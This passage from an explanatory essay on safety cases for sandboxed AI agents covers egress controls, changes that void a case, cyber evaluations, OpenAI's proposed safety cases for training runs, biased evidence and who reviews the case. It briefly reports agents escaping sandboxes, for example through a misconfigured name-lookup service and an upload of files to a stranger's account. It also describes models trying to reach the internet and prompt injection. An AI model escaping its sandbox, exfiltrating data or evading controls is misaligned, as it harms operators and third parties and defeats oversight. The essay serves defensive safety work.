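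This requirement concerns access to the internet at large, so an agent that controls the proxy could still send files to a stranger's account with the model provider, as in the Cowork upload. The wording also does not rule out escapes caused by mistakes. The September escape, through a misconfigured name-lookup service, came about five weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had said in August that it was still implementing the new requirements, so the incident may not show that the design was wrong. An operator should nonetheless require that no single misconfiguration can give an agent access to the internet.

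### What voids the case

A case applies to one system, so a change to that system can leave some or all of the case unsupported. The overnight case should state which changes stop the job until somebody repeats the relevant work.

- A new model invalidates the estimates of *a* and *f*, and the team has to repeat the escape attempts with that model.
- A new tool may create a route that passes no enforcement point.
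- A new credential widens what the agent can do on other machines.
- A new shared service may connect sandboxes to each other or give two controls a common cause of failure.
- A new task type changes what the agent has reason to try, and usually the boundary as well.

OpenAI's long-running model shows why the change of model comes first. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Those tests may have been adequate for models that gave up sooner.

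Software updates need a lighter rule. If every security patch voided the whole case, the team would have a reason to postpone patches, and the delay would be worse for security than an out-of-date document. The team could instead repeat the conformance test after each patch and the escape attempts once a month.

If anything listed in the table's last column is observed, the job should stop at once. Before it restarts, the team can follow the voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should first confirm that monitors, logs, egress allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. But the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover a successful prompt injection. In the overnight case, a successful injection should still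 count as a breach, because the policy forbids the effect whatever the cause.

### A coding job and a cyber evaluation

A case for a hacking test needs the same five sub-claims but cannot use all the same evidence. The tasks ask the model to exploit software, and the sandbox is software too. The evaluator should therefore assume that *a* equals one and base the argument entirely on *f*. Testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so the argument should not rely on those filters.

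In return, the hacking test's network can be stricter than the coding job's. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it cuts off the whole cluster. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from. In August it required its strictest safeguards for all cyber-related workloads. A hacking test also tends to involve many agents at once, so its top claim should give a breach rate for the whole exercise. If 1,000 agents each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a breach, at least one breach would occur in about 63% of exercises.

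The tolerated rate depends on who would be harmed. A bad overnight run mostly harms the company that started it, while a hacking agent that escapes may attack strangers who never accepted the risk. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that a laboratory should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Thezvi would accept some expected interference if the damage were bounded and the laboratory paid for it, but considers unbounded damage a very different situation. His condition is hard to meet for a test with internet access, because nobody can bound the damage in advance.

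### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

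The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use versions of the model still in training to attack the sandbox and every service it could touch, such as a package cache. They should also store transcripts where nobody can edit them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This rule would help if everyone were asleep, but it would not have helped in June, when staff read the alert and let the run continue.

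The proposal meets part of the York criticism by requiring an argument during development instead of afterwards. But it covers only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues criticise a similar plan for a separate "pretraining safety case", arguing that decisions at one stage affect risks at another. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Reviews at each stage could join the separate arguments if every reviewer sees the earlier ones.

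Thezvi calls the proposal far better than current practice, but he doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He distrusts its reliance on lists of risks. He also wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even if a control blocks it or the model gives up. Recording attempts is also useful in the overnight case, because a rise in *a* weakens the top claim before any breach occurs.

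### One-sided evidence

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and they usually want the system to run. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that a developer could present one compelling case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues discuss both objections.

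They reply that a properly made case collects evidence about risks throughout a system's life, and that Bowen and colleagues misread the British military rules, which require continued work after release. Safety engineers themselves have long complained about *paper safety*. *Safety Cases Explained* adds that even trying to sketch a case can expose gaps and assumptions. The billing team would probably find the missing CI row that way.

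These replies describe good practice, but they do not remove the incentive to argue for a decision already made. A risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, might offset that incentive, and some AI researchers propose reviewing one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that its inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that adding a risk case to a safety case would be useless for AI.

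OpenAI's guidelines include a smaller version of this idea, in which dissenters write "pre-mortems", accounts of how a run might go wrong. The overnight team can similarly write down the observations that would refute its argument before testing, and keep every failed test in the file with a record of what changed afterwards. Otherwise a reader might see one clean result without learning that it came after nine failures.

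### Who should check it

The team that built the sandbox should write the case, because it knows the system best, but someone else should decide whether the argument holds. Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review each case, and any of them can veto the run. IT之家 reports that the managers responsible for training would also answer for the case in their performance reviews. Thezvi would add board members and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the vetoes.

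Internal reviewers still share an employer and a schedule, and their veto is of little use if none of them dares to use it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his view that the problem lies in the companies' culture, at a deeper level than specific rules or laws.

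The US agencies recommend independent outside auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which could give auditors common criteria. But auditors also need evidence they can reproduce. OpenAI later proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. It would define these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The perplexity values it has published come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

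An engineer from the company's security team could review the overnight upgrade without a board committee. The engineer could repeat the conformance test, try to refute one sub-claim of their own choosing, and cancel the job if the attempt succeeds. The manager responsible for the billing data, who would have to explain a leak to customers, should decide whether to accept the residual risk.
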